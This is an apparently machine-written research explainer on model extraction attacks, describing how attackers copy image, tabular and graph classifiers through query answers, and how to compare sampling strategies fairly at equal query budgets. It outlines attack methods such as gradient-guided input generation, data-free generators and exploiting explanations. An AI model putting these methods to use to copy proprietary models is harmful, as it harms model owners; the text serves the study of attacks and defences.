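# Comparing query strategies for stealing neural networks at equal query budgets

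## How a neural network is copied through its answers

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without being able to look inside it. Inside a neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The owner trains the network with an algorithm that gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers on a large collection of examples. Training takes money, data and expertise, so many owners keep the finished network on a server and sell its predictions.

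Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little protection this gives. They trained models in their own accounts at two commercial prediction services, Amazon and BigML, and then attacked them through the interface that a paying customer would use. In one case 650 predictions, worth seven cents at Amazon's prices, were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tested. (That model was a logistic regression, roughly a neural network with a single layer. Larger networks take more work.)

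Researchers use a confusing number of names for the network under attack and its copy. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists nine for the network, including victim, oracle and mentor, and twelve for the copy, including knockoff, substitute and student. Target and surrogate are the plainest pair. The target is the network that the attacker can only query, and the surrogate is the copy that the attacker trains on the target's answers. A query is one input sent to the target together with the answer it returns.

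### The loop

Moshruba and Parsa (2026) ran a typical version of the attack on image classifiers in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, and their settings illustrate its steps.

1. The attacker starts with some inputs, in their case 100 images, ten from each of ten classes. Whatever inputs an attacker holds beforehand are the attacker's data. They may come from the target's own distribution, from a related one or from an unrelated one, and some attackers start with none.
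2. The attacker sends these inputs to the target and records the answers.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate on the recorded pairs, as one would train any classifier, except that the target's answers stand in for the true labels.
4. The attacker chooses or generates new inputs, often with the help of the half-trained surrogate, and sends those to the target too.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the attacker has spent the query budget, here 102,400 queries. The surrogate that comes out of the last round is the copy.

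The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may make, which can differ from the number an attack needs. Deciding what counts as one query requires care.

Attacks differ in step 4, where the attacker follows a rule called the sampling strategy. Moshruba and Parsa compared four. In the one they call Papernot, after the researcher who introduced it, the attacker changes every image collected so far by one small step in a direction that raises the surrogate's loss, moving the surrogate's prediction away from the target's answer. The attacker computes this direction on the surrogate because nobody outside the server can compute the target's gradients. Each round doubles the collection, from 100 to 200 to 400, and ten doublings use up the budget exactly. In another strategy, T-RND I-FGSM, the attacker pushes each image towards a different class picked at random, so that the new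 inputs spread over the regions of all the classes. In COLOR, a cruder strategy, the attacker ignores the surrogate and randomly shifts the image's brightness or colour balance.

The rest of the procedure is nearly the same for all four strategies. T-RND I-FGSM adds nine variants of each recent image and COLOR adds four. At those rates, they reach the budget in four and five rounds respectively, while Papernot takes ten, so their surrogates go through fewer rounds of training.

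### What one answer gives away

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) sorts an image classifier's answers into labels, sets of probabilities, and explanations that accompany either.

A label gives only the most likely class, so with ten classes it carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Every input on the same side of the boundary gets the same label, so the attacker cannot tell from one label how far away the boundary is. To find it, the attacker needs two inputs with different labels and then searches between them.

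Probabilities come as one number per class. Tramèr and colleagues show what the extra digits are worth in the case of two-class logistic regression, where the whole attack fits on a line. The target computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $x$ is an input with $d$ features, $w$ holds one weight per feature and $\beta$ is one further number. The attacker knows $x$, sees $p$, and can undo $\sigma$ to get $w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. So $d+1$ queries, with suitably independent inputs, give enough equations to solve for the entire model. On the models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, that came to 41 queries on average. When they allowed themselves only labels, the best of their retraining attacks needed 827 on average to agree with the target on over 99% of inputs.

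A deep network has no such simple solution, but getting more numbers per answer still helps. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers, and every paper that compared probabilities with labels got better surrogates from probabilities.

Explanations are extra output that a service provides to show why the target answered as it did. A common one is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that for a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ the gradient is simply $w$, so one query is enough to copy the model. The paper also tests a small convolutional network (a design suited to images) that reads handwritten digits. The surrogate needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy with gradients and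 1,000 without them. Each gradient provides 784 numbers, one for each pixel in the image, which helps explain the advantage.

Another kind of explanation is the counterfactual, a similar input that would have received a different answer. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) note that a counterfactual locates the boundary for the attacker without any search. They also call for comparison with the same attacker on the same budget but without explanations. Many of the studies they reviewed also changed something else, such as the sampling strategy, so it is impossible to tell how much the explanation contributed.

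### What counts as a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) describe two kinds of attacker in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A thief wants to use the surrogate in place of the target. An attacker on reconnaissance wants to study the surrogate in order to attack the target later, for instance with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. These attackers need different copies, so the paper distinguishes three goals.

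The easiest is task accuracy. Write $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the surrogate, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the test inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for their true labels. Then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The target appears nowhere in this formula.

Fidelity puts the target's answer where the true label was:

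$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big].$$

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) stresses that an attacker with this goal wants to reproduce the target's predictions, even the wrong ones.

A surrogate's fidelity can vary greatly with the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the target's own training images, which were small pictures of clothes, and full details of how its owner had trained it. The surrogates agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures but only 60.2% of inputs made of random pixels. Also copying the random seeds of the training run raised agreement on the test pictures only to 93.7%.

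The third goal, functional equivalence, does not depend on a test set. It requires $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$, exactly or within a stated tolerance. A functionally equivalent surrogate has 100% fidelity on any test set, but agreement on ten thousand test inputs does not establish functional equivalence, because the two models may differ on inputs that were not tested.

An attacker can also try to recover the parameters themselves, but in a ReLU network, the most common kind, queries can determine them only up to changes that leave the network's function the same. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights going into a unit, along with the constant it adds, and halving the weights going out therefore leaves the function unchanged. So does reordering the units within a layer. Recovering the parameters up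 to such changes also gives the attacker a functionally equivalent copy.

Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with a crease wherever a unit switches between zero and a positive value. The attacker queries points along a straight line through input space until they find a crease, then measures how the slope of the output changes across it. This change reveals that unit's incoming weights, apart from their scale and sign. After repeating this for every unit and determining the signs, the attacker solves for the last layer with ordinary least squares. The attack involves no training, but it relies on the strong assumption that the attacker can get the network's raw output scores as 64-bit numbers.

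### An accurate surrogate that is a poor copy

Suppose the test set is ten photographs of cats and dogs. The target classifies seven of them correctly and the surrogate nine, as follows.

| Photographs | Target | Surrogate | Counts towards accuracy | Counts towards fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right | yes | yes |
| 7 | right | wrong | no | no |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | right | yes | no |

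The surrogate's accuracy is 9/10 and its fidelity is 6/10. It would suit a thief who wanted a free classifier of cats and dogs, since it is more accurate than the target. It is much less useful to an attacker looking for photographs that fool the target, because it correctly classifies all three photographs that the target gets wrong, and its only mistake is on a photograph that the target gets right.

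However, the gap between the two scores is never larger than the target's error rate. When the target labels an input correctly, agreeing with it means giving the true label, so the input counts towards both scores or neither. Only the target's mistakes can make the scores differ. In the example, the error rate and the gap are both 30%. When the target is accurate, the scores are almost equal. One of Jagielski and colleagues' targets was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and a surrogate trained with 4,000 queries to it had an accuracy of 93.29% and a fidelity of 93.99%.

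Surrogates with equal fidelity aren't necessarily interchangeable. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, computed families of surrogates with nearly the same fidelity to one target and found that members of a family could differ considerably in other respects, such as how evenly they treat different groups of people.

### The freedom that a budget leaves

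Once the budget is fixed, the attacker's main choice left in dealing with the target is which inputs to send, since the owner has already decided what the target is and what kind of answer it gives. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats this choice as a case of active learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to get by with few labels by carefully picking which examples to label. Here the target supplies the labels, a job normally done by a human expert.

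How the attacker trains the surrogate also matters, sometimes enormously. With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues got a surrogate with 53.35% accuracy from plain training and one with 87.98% from a method that also learns from unlabeled images. The second surrogate was also more accurate than one produced by plain training with 4,000 queries. The attacker's main choice in using the query budget is which inputs to send, but a surrogate's good score may owe more to how it was trained.

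Tramèr and colleagues made an early comparison of sampling strategies at equal budgets, for targets that return only labels. The first strategy draws inputs uniformly at random. The second, line search, looks along lines for points close to the target's decision boundary. The third, an adaptive strategy, trains a surrogate, picks new inputs where the surrogate is least certain, and repeats. For logistic regression with two classes, line search and the adaptive strategy both beat random inputs, and the adaptive strategy did best. With more classes, the adaptive strategy was still best, but line search did no better than random. On small neural networks, neither gave much benefit over random inputs at the budgets they tried. An older attack designed for two-class linear models did worse than the adaptive strategy at small budgets but better at large ones.

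The ranking of strategies changes with the target and the budget, which makes it hard to interpret. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) raises a more basic doubt by suggesting that much of the reported success of extraction comes from data the attacker already held, and less of it from the queries. A better surrogate may not mean that its query strategy found the inputs that carry the most information about the target. That depends on what makes a comparison between two strategies fair, and on how much a win under those conditions can show.

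## What a query budget counts and when two budgets are equal

A paper may report that an attack used 50,000 queries without making clear whether the attacker had reached a limit, the surrogate had stopped improving, or the experimenters had run out of images. Oliynyk and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish the query budget from the number of queries, which the literature often treats as the same quantity. A query budget is an outside limit on the attacker, which may come from the service's rate limit, the price per prediction, or a monitoring system that blocks suspicious customers. They use "number of queries" to mean what the attack itself requires, for instance to train the surrogate until further answers no longer improve it. An attacker gets the full benefit of an attack only if that number fits within the budget.

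Readers can seldom make this separation from published figures. Oliynyk and colleagues compared 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and recorded the largest number of queries in each, which is only an upper bound on what the attack needed. An attack listed at 50,000 queries may have achieved nearly all of its result with the first 10,000. They add that attacks stopped at an external limit and attacks run to convergence in effect represent different attackers, and they leave open how to compare the two.

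A matched budget avoids part of this difficulty because every method gets the same query limit, however many queries it would otherwise have needed. But researchers must choose the limit and what counts toward it, and either choice can change which method wins.

### The budgets in published experiments

Most of the experiments in those 47 papers used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries. Hardly any used between 50,000 and 100,000, or between 500,000 and a million, but many used more than a million. Those above a million are mostly data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In a data-free attack, the attacker has no real images and has to synthesise every input, and the surrogate usually takes millions of queries to converge. Attackers with real images tend to stop much earlier because they run out of images.

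Oliynyk and colleagues also divide each figure by the number of examples in the target's training set. Most attacks use between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while the data-free attacks that make millions of queries use 100 or more. In their 2023 survey, they had suggested dividing by the number of the target's parameters instead. Such ratios help compare attacks on different targets. When every method attacks the same target, they don't change the ranking, because every count has the same divisor.

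Many real attackers would have far fewer queries than this. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of practitioners in which the most common answer was that nobody could query the model at all. Unlimited access came second, but some limits were below 1,000 or even 100 queries. A monitoring defence may also block a suspicious customer after as few as 100 queries. Only a small fraction of the 47 papers used fewer than 1,000. Since the ranking of strategies can change with the budget, as it did in Tramèr and colleagues' tests, a strategy's win at 50,000 queries is weak evidence that it would also win at 500.

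### What uses up the budget

The safest rule is to count every input that reaches the target, whatever the attacker does with the output. Published counts do not always follow this rule.

Whether the starting set counts toward the budget matters more when the budget is small. The 102,400 queries in Moshruba and Parsa's experiments include the 100 images with which the attacker begins, and leaving them out would hardly matter. In an attack with 250 queries, a starting set of 100 would take up 40% of the budget. An attacker who already knows the true labels of these images and trains on those labels uses no queries on them, but has an advantage in data that the query count doesn't show.

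Validation labels are easier to overlook. An attacker can hold back some inputs and check the surrogates against the target's answers to them, to decide when to stop training or which of several surrogates to keep. Each of those answers takes a query, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend including them in the budget. If two methods each train on 5,000 answers and one uses another 2,000 for validation, their budgets are 5,000 and 7,000 queries.

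Some queries never become training examples at all. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, train a second network, called a generator, to produce images on which the surrogate and the target disagree. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement would change if an image changed a little. The target is hidden on a server, so the attacker queries the image, shifts it slightly in a random direction, queries it again and compares the answers. Trying more directions gives a better estimate and costs more queries. In their set-up the surrogate gets five training steps for every one that the generator gets. With $m$ random directions per generator step, the share of the budget that trains the surrogate directly is

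$$r = \frac{5}{5 + (m+1)},$$

which is 71% for $m=1$ and 31% for $m=10$.

A careless count could reverse the ranking of these two settings. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Truong and colleagues needed 10.04 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten, so one direction was about twice as economical. Had they counted only the answers on which the surrogate trained, the totals would have been about 7.2 million and 6.25 million, and ten directions would have looked slightly better. (The measurements seem to be noisy, since eight directions took fewer queries than five.)

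The rule also covers answers the attacker throws away. Someone who sends 10,000 candidate images to the target, keeps the 2,000 with the least certain answers and trains on those has made 10,000 queries. If the attacker had ranked the candidates with the surrogate instead, only 2,000 would have reached the target. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* that attacks which select inputs step by step may need scores for the whole pool of candidates, from either the target or the surrogate, and that the two options require very different resources.

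Tuning, which means trying different settings of the attack to see which works best, also uses queries. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their totals leave these queries out, although their early experiments suggested that accuracy could be sensitive to the settings. A real attacker with a single budget would have to use some of it on failed attempts.

A query budget can count every request or only distinct inputs. If the target always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a request gives the attacker no new information, so a sensible attacker stores the first answer and the two counts are equal. They differ when an attack resends inputs wastefully. Requests are then the better measure, because each one counts towards the service's limit and its bill. The counts also differ when the target's answers are partly random, as with language models that sample their text, because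 each repeat may add information. Reusing a stored answer adds to neither count. Zhu and colleagues, for example, send each image to the target once, at full size, and then train the surrogate on random crops of it, all paired with that one answer.

A service that explains its predictions with LIME or SHAP, two common methods, may run the model on many altered versions of the customer's input to produce a single explanation. Oksuz and colleagues want researchers to state whether they count requests or model evaluations. Requests are the natural unit for an attacker who faces a rate limit or pays by the request. Evaluations matter for the owner's computing costs and give some idea of how much a response may reveal. Oksuz and colleagues also mention that attackers can spread their queries over several identities, in which case the per-account limit is not the attacker's total budget.

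Finally, two targets may return very different amounts of detail for the same number of queries. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier. With 5,000 queries in each case, the surrogate reached an accuracy of about 81.6% when the target returned one label per image and 88.8% when it returned ten probabilities.

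A budget could count the numbers returned instead of the queries. The 10 gradients that replaced 1,000 ordinary queries in Milli and colleagues' experiment contain 7,840 numbers, so by this count the gradients use more of the budget. But a gradient entry and a label don't carry the same amount of information, and there is no agreed rate for converting one into the other. Oksuz and colleagues suggest reporting the number of requests together with the size and precision of each response. A simpler solution when comparing sampling strategies is to give all of them the same kind of answer.

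### One budget, a fixed fidelity or a whole curve

Agreement on counting still leaves the question of how many queries to allow. The usual design fixes one budget and compares the surrogates at the end. Two invented methods show how much depends on the choice. If $q$ is the number of queries, let their fidelity in percent be

$$F_A(q) = 10 + \frac{72\,q}{q+1000}, \qquad F_B(q) = 10 + \frac{84\,q}{q+4500}.$$

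Both methods start at 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. Method A improves faster but levels off at 82%, while method B levels off at 94%.

| Query budget | Fidelity of A | Fidelity of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46.0% | 25.3% | A |
| 5,000 | 70.0% | 54.2% | A |
| 20,000 | 78.6% | 78.6% | neither |
| 50,000 | 80.6% | 87.1% | B |
| 100,000 | 81.3% | 90.4% | B |

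A leads B by almost 16 points at 5,000 queries but trails by more than 6 at 50,000. Two groups that each test at one of these budgets will therefore report opposite winners, though both have matched their budgets properly and both reports are true. The curves cross at 20,000 queries, within the range used in most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues surveyed.

Oliynyk and colleagues list several ways researchers may set the query budget: a limit fixed in advance, the point where the surrogate converges, the figure that earlier attacks reported, or the number needed to match their performance. All are defensible, but for curves like the ones above they could lead to different winners, and a researcher who has already seen the curves can choose the budget that favors the new method.

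The experimenter can instead fix the fidelity and count the queries each method needs to reach it. For 70%, A needs 5,000 queries and B needs 11,250. For 80%, A needs 35,000 and B needs 22,500. For 90%, B needs 90,000 and A never reaches that level. Which method does better therefore also depends on the level chosen, and a method that never reaches it has no query count to compare.

Fixing the fidelity has the advantage of showing how many queries an attack saves, which an attacker can convert into money or time. Fixing the fidelity and fixing the budget can also give quite different impressions of the same experiment. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test of MEGEX, an attack that uses gradient explanations, against a re-run of Truong and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10. With 20 million queries each, MEGEX's surrogate reached 91.61% accuracy and the other attack's reached 81.13%, a gap of about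 ten points. But MEGEX had already reached 81.13% after 2.5 million queries, so it needed only an eighth as many to match the other attack.

A curve of fidelity against queries contains both comparisons and shows where the ranking of the methods changes. In 2026, Oksuz and colleagues recommended such a curve for attacks that train a surrogate, along with a comparison of the queries needed to reach a fixed fidelity, because final accuracy alone may not show whether explanations save an attacker ten queries or millions.

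They call it an "anytime" curve, but its points depend on the planned length of the run. Truong and colleagues reduce the size of the training steps at 10%, 30% and 50% of the planned run, so a surrogate that has used 5 million of a planned 20 million queries may well be worse than one from a run planned for 5 million. If the attacker knows the budget beforehand, each point on the curve should therefore come from its own run. Truong and colleagues published a plot of this kind, showing accuracy against a range of budgets. If the service may block the attacker at any moment, readings should instead come from one long run. Separate runs take a lot of computation, since six budgets with three random seeds each already mean eighteen runs per method.

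Averaging the curve into a single score brings back the original problem, because the ranking then depends on the range of budgets averaged. In the invented example, A has the higher average over budgets from zero to 20,000, but B has the higher average from zero to 100,000.

### A budget at which a rival cannot work

A single matched budget may also be too small for one of the methods to work. Shi and colleagues compared their attack with five data-free attacks on CIFAR-10, allowing each 5,000 queries and only labels as answers. Their surrogate reached 81.58% accuracy. The best of the five, DisGuide, reached 12.57%, and the other four were even closer to the 10% expected from guessing.

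The reason is that the attacks get their images differently. Shi and colleagues use a diffusion model, a ready-made image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits a text prompt. They prompt it with "a photo of a" followed by a class name, collect 200,000 pictures and train the surrogate on them before querying the target. They then send some of the pictures to the target and train the surrogate further on its outputs. The rival attacks have to train a generator from scratch during the attack, which uses up queries.

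Five thousand queries allow very little of that training. Truong and colleagues' attack, one of the five, processes images in batches of 256. With their settings and one random direction, each round of training takes 1,792 queries, so 5,000 queries run out before the end of the third round. Their standard budget of 20 million is enough for about 11,000 rounds, and with it they reported an accuracy of 88.1% when the answers were probabilities. Shi and colleagues themselves observed that at 5,000 queries the rivals' generators still produced images close to random noise and their training did not converge.

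One can therefore object that the choice of budget decided the outcome in advance. The experiment shows that these rivals fail at 5,000 queries, but it does not measure how useful their inputs would be once the generators had learned to produce proper images.

Shi and colleagues partly answered this objection with a further test on CIFAR-10. They kept their own budget fixed and allowed the rivals up to 500,000 queries, a hundred times as many. Their lead was much smaller than the 69 points of the first comparison, but they still reported it as at least 20.8%. This makes the result considerably more convincing, though 500,000 queries is only a fortieth of the budget Truong and colleagues used to reach 88.1%.

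The comparison can also be defended without the extra test. A query budget represents what an attacker can do, so the comparison does not have to give every attack the conditions it needs. If a service cuts customers off after 5,000 queries, its owner has no reason to worry about an attack that needs 20 million. The practitioners' limits, where they exist, are mostly lower than that. For an owner who wants to know which attack is dangerous at 5,000 queries, the comparison is fair, and the rivals' failure is part of the answer.

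The reply works for claims about attacks as a whole, but it does not support the further claim that the winner chose more informative inputs. In Shi and colleagues' other results, the surrogate had an accuracy of 80.6% with no queries, so the 5,000 queries seem to have added about one point. (One passage of the paper gives 87% for 5,000 queries, which doesn't fit its tables.) A surrogate can score this high without queries because they measured accuracy and not fidelity. On another set of images, with ten classes, they allowed 30 queries and reached 73.64%. Thirty labels from ten classes carry at most about 100 bits, so it is unlikely that much of the surrogate's skill came from them.

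The queries mattered more when the surrogate had nothing else to learn from. Without the earlier training on generated pictures, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.9%. That is still far above DisGuide's 12.57%, so realistic pictures were probably much better queries than the near-noise that the rival methods sent. But most of the gain from 47.9% to 81.58% came from pictures that the target never saw. A curve that begins at zero queries shows this, unlike a table with a single budget. Shi and colleagues published such a curve, in which their surrogate improved from 80.6% at zero queries to 87.86% at 200,000.

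Experimenters can also deliberately set unequal budgets that put their own method at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues gave their data-free attack 100,000 queries on CIFAR-10, while its rivals had between 100,000 and 20 million. Their surrogate reached 94.37%, and the best rival, also with 100,000 queries, reached 90.66%. A method that wins with fewer queries than its rivals would probably also win with more, so its lead is unlikely to come from the rivals having too few queries.

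Researchers can still object to how others ran their attacks. Truong and colleagues' attack, run on CIFAR-10 with its full budget of 20 million queries, reached 88.1% in the original paper, 81.13% in the re-run that Oksuz and colleagues cite, and only 40.61% in Zhu and colleagues' re-run. The targets differed, which may explain some of the spread, but a gap of more than 40 points suggests that the settings mattered a great deal. Truong and colleagues had a similar problem reproducing MAZE, a competing attack whose developers declined to share their code. The best reproduction they managed reached 45.6%, well short of the published result. Printing a rival's published score next to the re-run score would at least let readers see the gap.

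## What must be equal besides the number of queries

Suppose two sampling strategies each get 10,000 queries, counted in the same way, and their surrogates reach fidelities of 86% and 81%. The first strategy may have chosen better inputs, but the five-point gap may also come from a better pool of images to choose from, a surrogate with useful pretraining, a longer training run or luck. These other advantages need not use any queries, so equal budgets don't remove them.

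Some of them are large. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues tried 180 attack configurations on each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels. The table below shows how fidelity changed for one of these targets, at a budget of 10,000 queries, when they changed one factor.

| What changed | From | To | Fidelity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's data | artificial images | CINIC-10, photographs of the same ten classes | 73.40% to 84.69% | 11.29 |
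| Attacker's data | artificial images | CIFAR-10, the target's own distribution | 73.40% to 91.01% | 17.61 |
| Surrogate | a small network trained from scratch | a larger, pre-trained network | 81.05% to 91.01% | 9.96 |
| Sampling strategy | random choice | active learning | 73.40% to 78.55% | 5.15 |

The last row shows the largest gain in fidelity that active learning achieved in any of their tests on artificial images. Across all budgets, targets and strategies tested on those images, replacing random choice changed fidelity by between −3.79 and +5.58 points. On real images, the optimised attacks they list for this target beat random choice by only 0.4 to 1.7 points. If two papers use different data or surrogates, those differences could easily hide a gain of this size or produce a false one.

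### What the attacker holds and sees

In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues group attacks by what the attacker knows. The groups differ in the source of the attacker's data, the kind of answer the target gives, and whether the surrogate has the same architecture as the target. With the four sources and three kinds of answer described earlier, this makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, and they argue that only attacks with the same combination can be compared fairly.

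Few papers pass this test. The largest group, in which the attacker has unrelated data, sees only labels and uses a different architecture from the target's, contains at most 11 of the 47 papers. Two of those 11 are included only because they don't make clear which architecture they used. A quarter of the combinations of conditions have no papers, and more than half have three or fewer. A new attack may therefore have hardly any published attacks to be compared with under the same conditions.

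Conditions can differ even within a group. Researchers disagree on whether to call it original data when an experimenter trains the target on half of a dataset and gives the attacker the other half. An attack called "data-free" may have used real images to train its generator. The grouping also leaves out whether the surrogate was pre-trained, because 29 of the 47 papers don't mention it.

A sampling strategy can only choose from the attacker's pool of data, so a better pool can make a strategy look better than it is. *Attackers Can Do Better* describes a case where the number of queries also differed. Correia-Silva and colleagues found that surrogates trained on unrelated images sometimes beat surrogates trained on images from the right domain, and concluded that random real images were enough. But one of the attacks with unrelated images used 3.4 million queries, while its in-domain counterpart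 used 269,000.

Changing the attacker's data can reverse a ranking. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve attacks at equal query budgets on graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers in a citation network. When the attacker had real features and links, MEA0 averaged 83.75% fidelity over seven graphs and AdvMEA averaged 63.77%. Without real data, MEA0 fell to 19.58%, while AdvMEA stayed at 64.37%.

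*Beyond Labeling Oracles* measures how much of an attack's success comes from good data. In the main experiment, the attacker could make as many queries as the target had training examples. The attacker had some of the target's training images and filled the rest of the budget with other inputs, such as random pixels or photographs from other datasets. With the extra queries, an attacker who had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images improved by up to 50%, while one who had half of them improved by at most 1.4%.

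This shows that a strategy's apparent value depends on what the attacker starts with, but part of the contrast is a ceiling effect. With half the training images and no extra queries, the surrogate already had an accuracy of 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the target, so no strategy could have added much more than three points. Experimenters comparing strategies should therefore choose a starting set that leaves room for improvement.

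The paper also compares three sources of labels for the training images: the target's probabilities, the target's predicted labels, and the true labels from the dataset. The surrogates did almost equally well with all three, and they learned noticeably faster from the target's answers only when the attacker had very little data. The paper concludes that for an attacker with good data, the target does little more than supply labels.

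That conclusion is convincing for accuracy, which the experiment measured, but much weaker for fidelity. A network usually classifies its own training images correctly, so the target's labels were probably almost identical to the true labels. The experiment therefore could not show much about whether queries reveal the target's particular mistakes, which separate fidelity from accuracy.

The kind of answer matters too, even if every strategy receives the same kind, because it changes how far one strategy leads another. In the same paper, an attacker who held 1% of the training images and filled the budget with random pixels reached 26.43% accuracy from labels and 47.24% from probabilities. With photographs of house numbers instead of random pixels, the figures were 68.14% and 75.33%. The photographs therefore led by about 42 points with labels and 28 with probabilities.

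### The surrogate and its training

A pre-trained surrogate has learned from a large collection of images, often ImageNet, before the attack begins. This helps most when queries are few. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same target as in the table above, Oliynyk and colleagues got 51.01% fidelity from SimpleNet, a small network trained from scratch, and 82.50% from a pre-trained ResNet-18. With 45,000 images, the gap shrank from 31 points to two. If a new strategy is tested with a pre-trained surrogate and its rivals' published scores came from surrogates without pre-training, readers may credit the strategy with most of the difference in scores.

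Those figures don't separate the effect of pre-training from that of architecture, because all the ResNets were pre-trained and SimpleNet wasn't. ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-34 by almost four points at 1,000 queries, but the two were nearly equal at 45,000, so the best architecture can depend on the budget. Using the same surrogate for every strategy makes the comparison fair, but the result may hold only for that surrogate, so the comparison is worth repeating with a second one.

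Comparisons must also use the same target model, not just the same target architecture. SimpleNet surrogates trained on 45,000 artificial images agreed on 68.34% of test images with a ResNet-34 that was not pre-trained, and on 51.01% with one that was.

A more accurate target is usually easier to copy, because surrogates learn a target's mistakes badly. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, fidelity was 91.71%, 93.40% and 95.44% for targets with accuracies of 91.76%, 93.61% and 97.14%. When surrogate and target had the same architecture, the surrogate reproduced 95% to 98% of the target's correct predictions but only 21% to 51% of its wrong ones. (Oliynyk and colleagues call the target's accuracy a limiting factor, but it isn't a strict ceiling, since one of their surrogates reached 91.95% fidelity to the target with 91.76% accuracy.) A strategy tested on a better target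 can therefore score higher even if it didn't choose better inputs.

Training can make a bigger difference than any of this. As described earlier, Jagielski and colleagues gained about 35 points at 250 queries by also training on unlabeled images. A subtler problem is that strategies with different numbers of query rounds, like those of Moshruba and Parsa, may give their surrogates different amounts of training. The simplest remedy is to discard these surrogates when the budget runs out and train a new one from the same starting point on each strategy's collected answers, so that any systematic difference must come from those answers.

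Using identical settings for every method can favor the methods that those settings happen to suit. Zhao and colleagues used common settings in their benchmark instead of tuning each method for each graph. One defence they tested, which hides an ownership mark in a network, lowered accuracy by 0.34 points in its original evaluation and by about 7.5 points in theirs. They attribute the difference to the lack of tuning and to a smaller network. Giving every method the same number of tuning trials is probably fairer than using identical settings, as long as the experimenter counts the queries that the trials use.

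Computing time can differ enormously at the same query budget. On a graph of products sold together, MEA0 took about two minutes and an attack called Realistic took 840, because Realistic also trains a model to reconstruct links. Realistic still had lower average fidelity over the seven graphs (76.70%, against 83.75% for MEA0), but more computing might raise fidelity in other cases. An attacker could use the extra 838 minutes to train hundreds of MEA0 surrogates and combine them, so a strategy that wins after far more computing should also be compared with a rival given the same time.

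### Changing one component at a time

The most careful separation of causes so far is in *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack on models for tabular data. *CUTPURSE* separately analyses the parts of an earlier attack, Autolycus, which exploits the explanations that a service returns with its predictions. Autolycus starts from a few records and asks for a prediction and an explanation of each. It then changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, one at a time, and sends the altered records as new queries.

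LIME divides the range of each numerical feature into bins, and its explanation also includes the edges of the bin that the record's value falls into. Autolycus places its next queries just beyond those edges. The original evaluation showed that the whole attack worked, but not whether the ranking, the edges or the way of generating queries was responsible.

Magara and colleagues tested each part on six datasets and five types of model, making 30 pairs. The query budget was 1,000, or 100 for the smallest dataset. For each pair, they split the data in ten different ways and trained a new target on each split. Within a split, the versions being compared attacked the same target with the same starting records and random-number state, so a lucky split or an easy target would help both versions.

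Each row of the table below gives the average change in fidelity, in percentage points, when one part of the attack changes.

| Change | Pairs | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's feature ranking instead of random features | 30 | −0.16 | −1.77 to +1.35 |
| LIME's feature ranking instead of random features | 30 | −0.64 | −2.53 to +1.18 |
| Steps from LIME's bin edges instead of from the current value | 30 | +6.66 | +2.70 to +11.14 |
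| The service's bin edges instead of the attacker's own | 12 | −0.71 | −1.51 to +0.01 |
| Adding diverse and boundary queries, datasets with continuous features | 20 | +5.9 | not given |
| Adding diverse and boundary queries, categorical datasets | 10 | −1.7 | not given |

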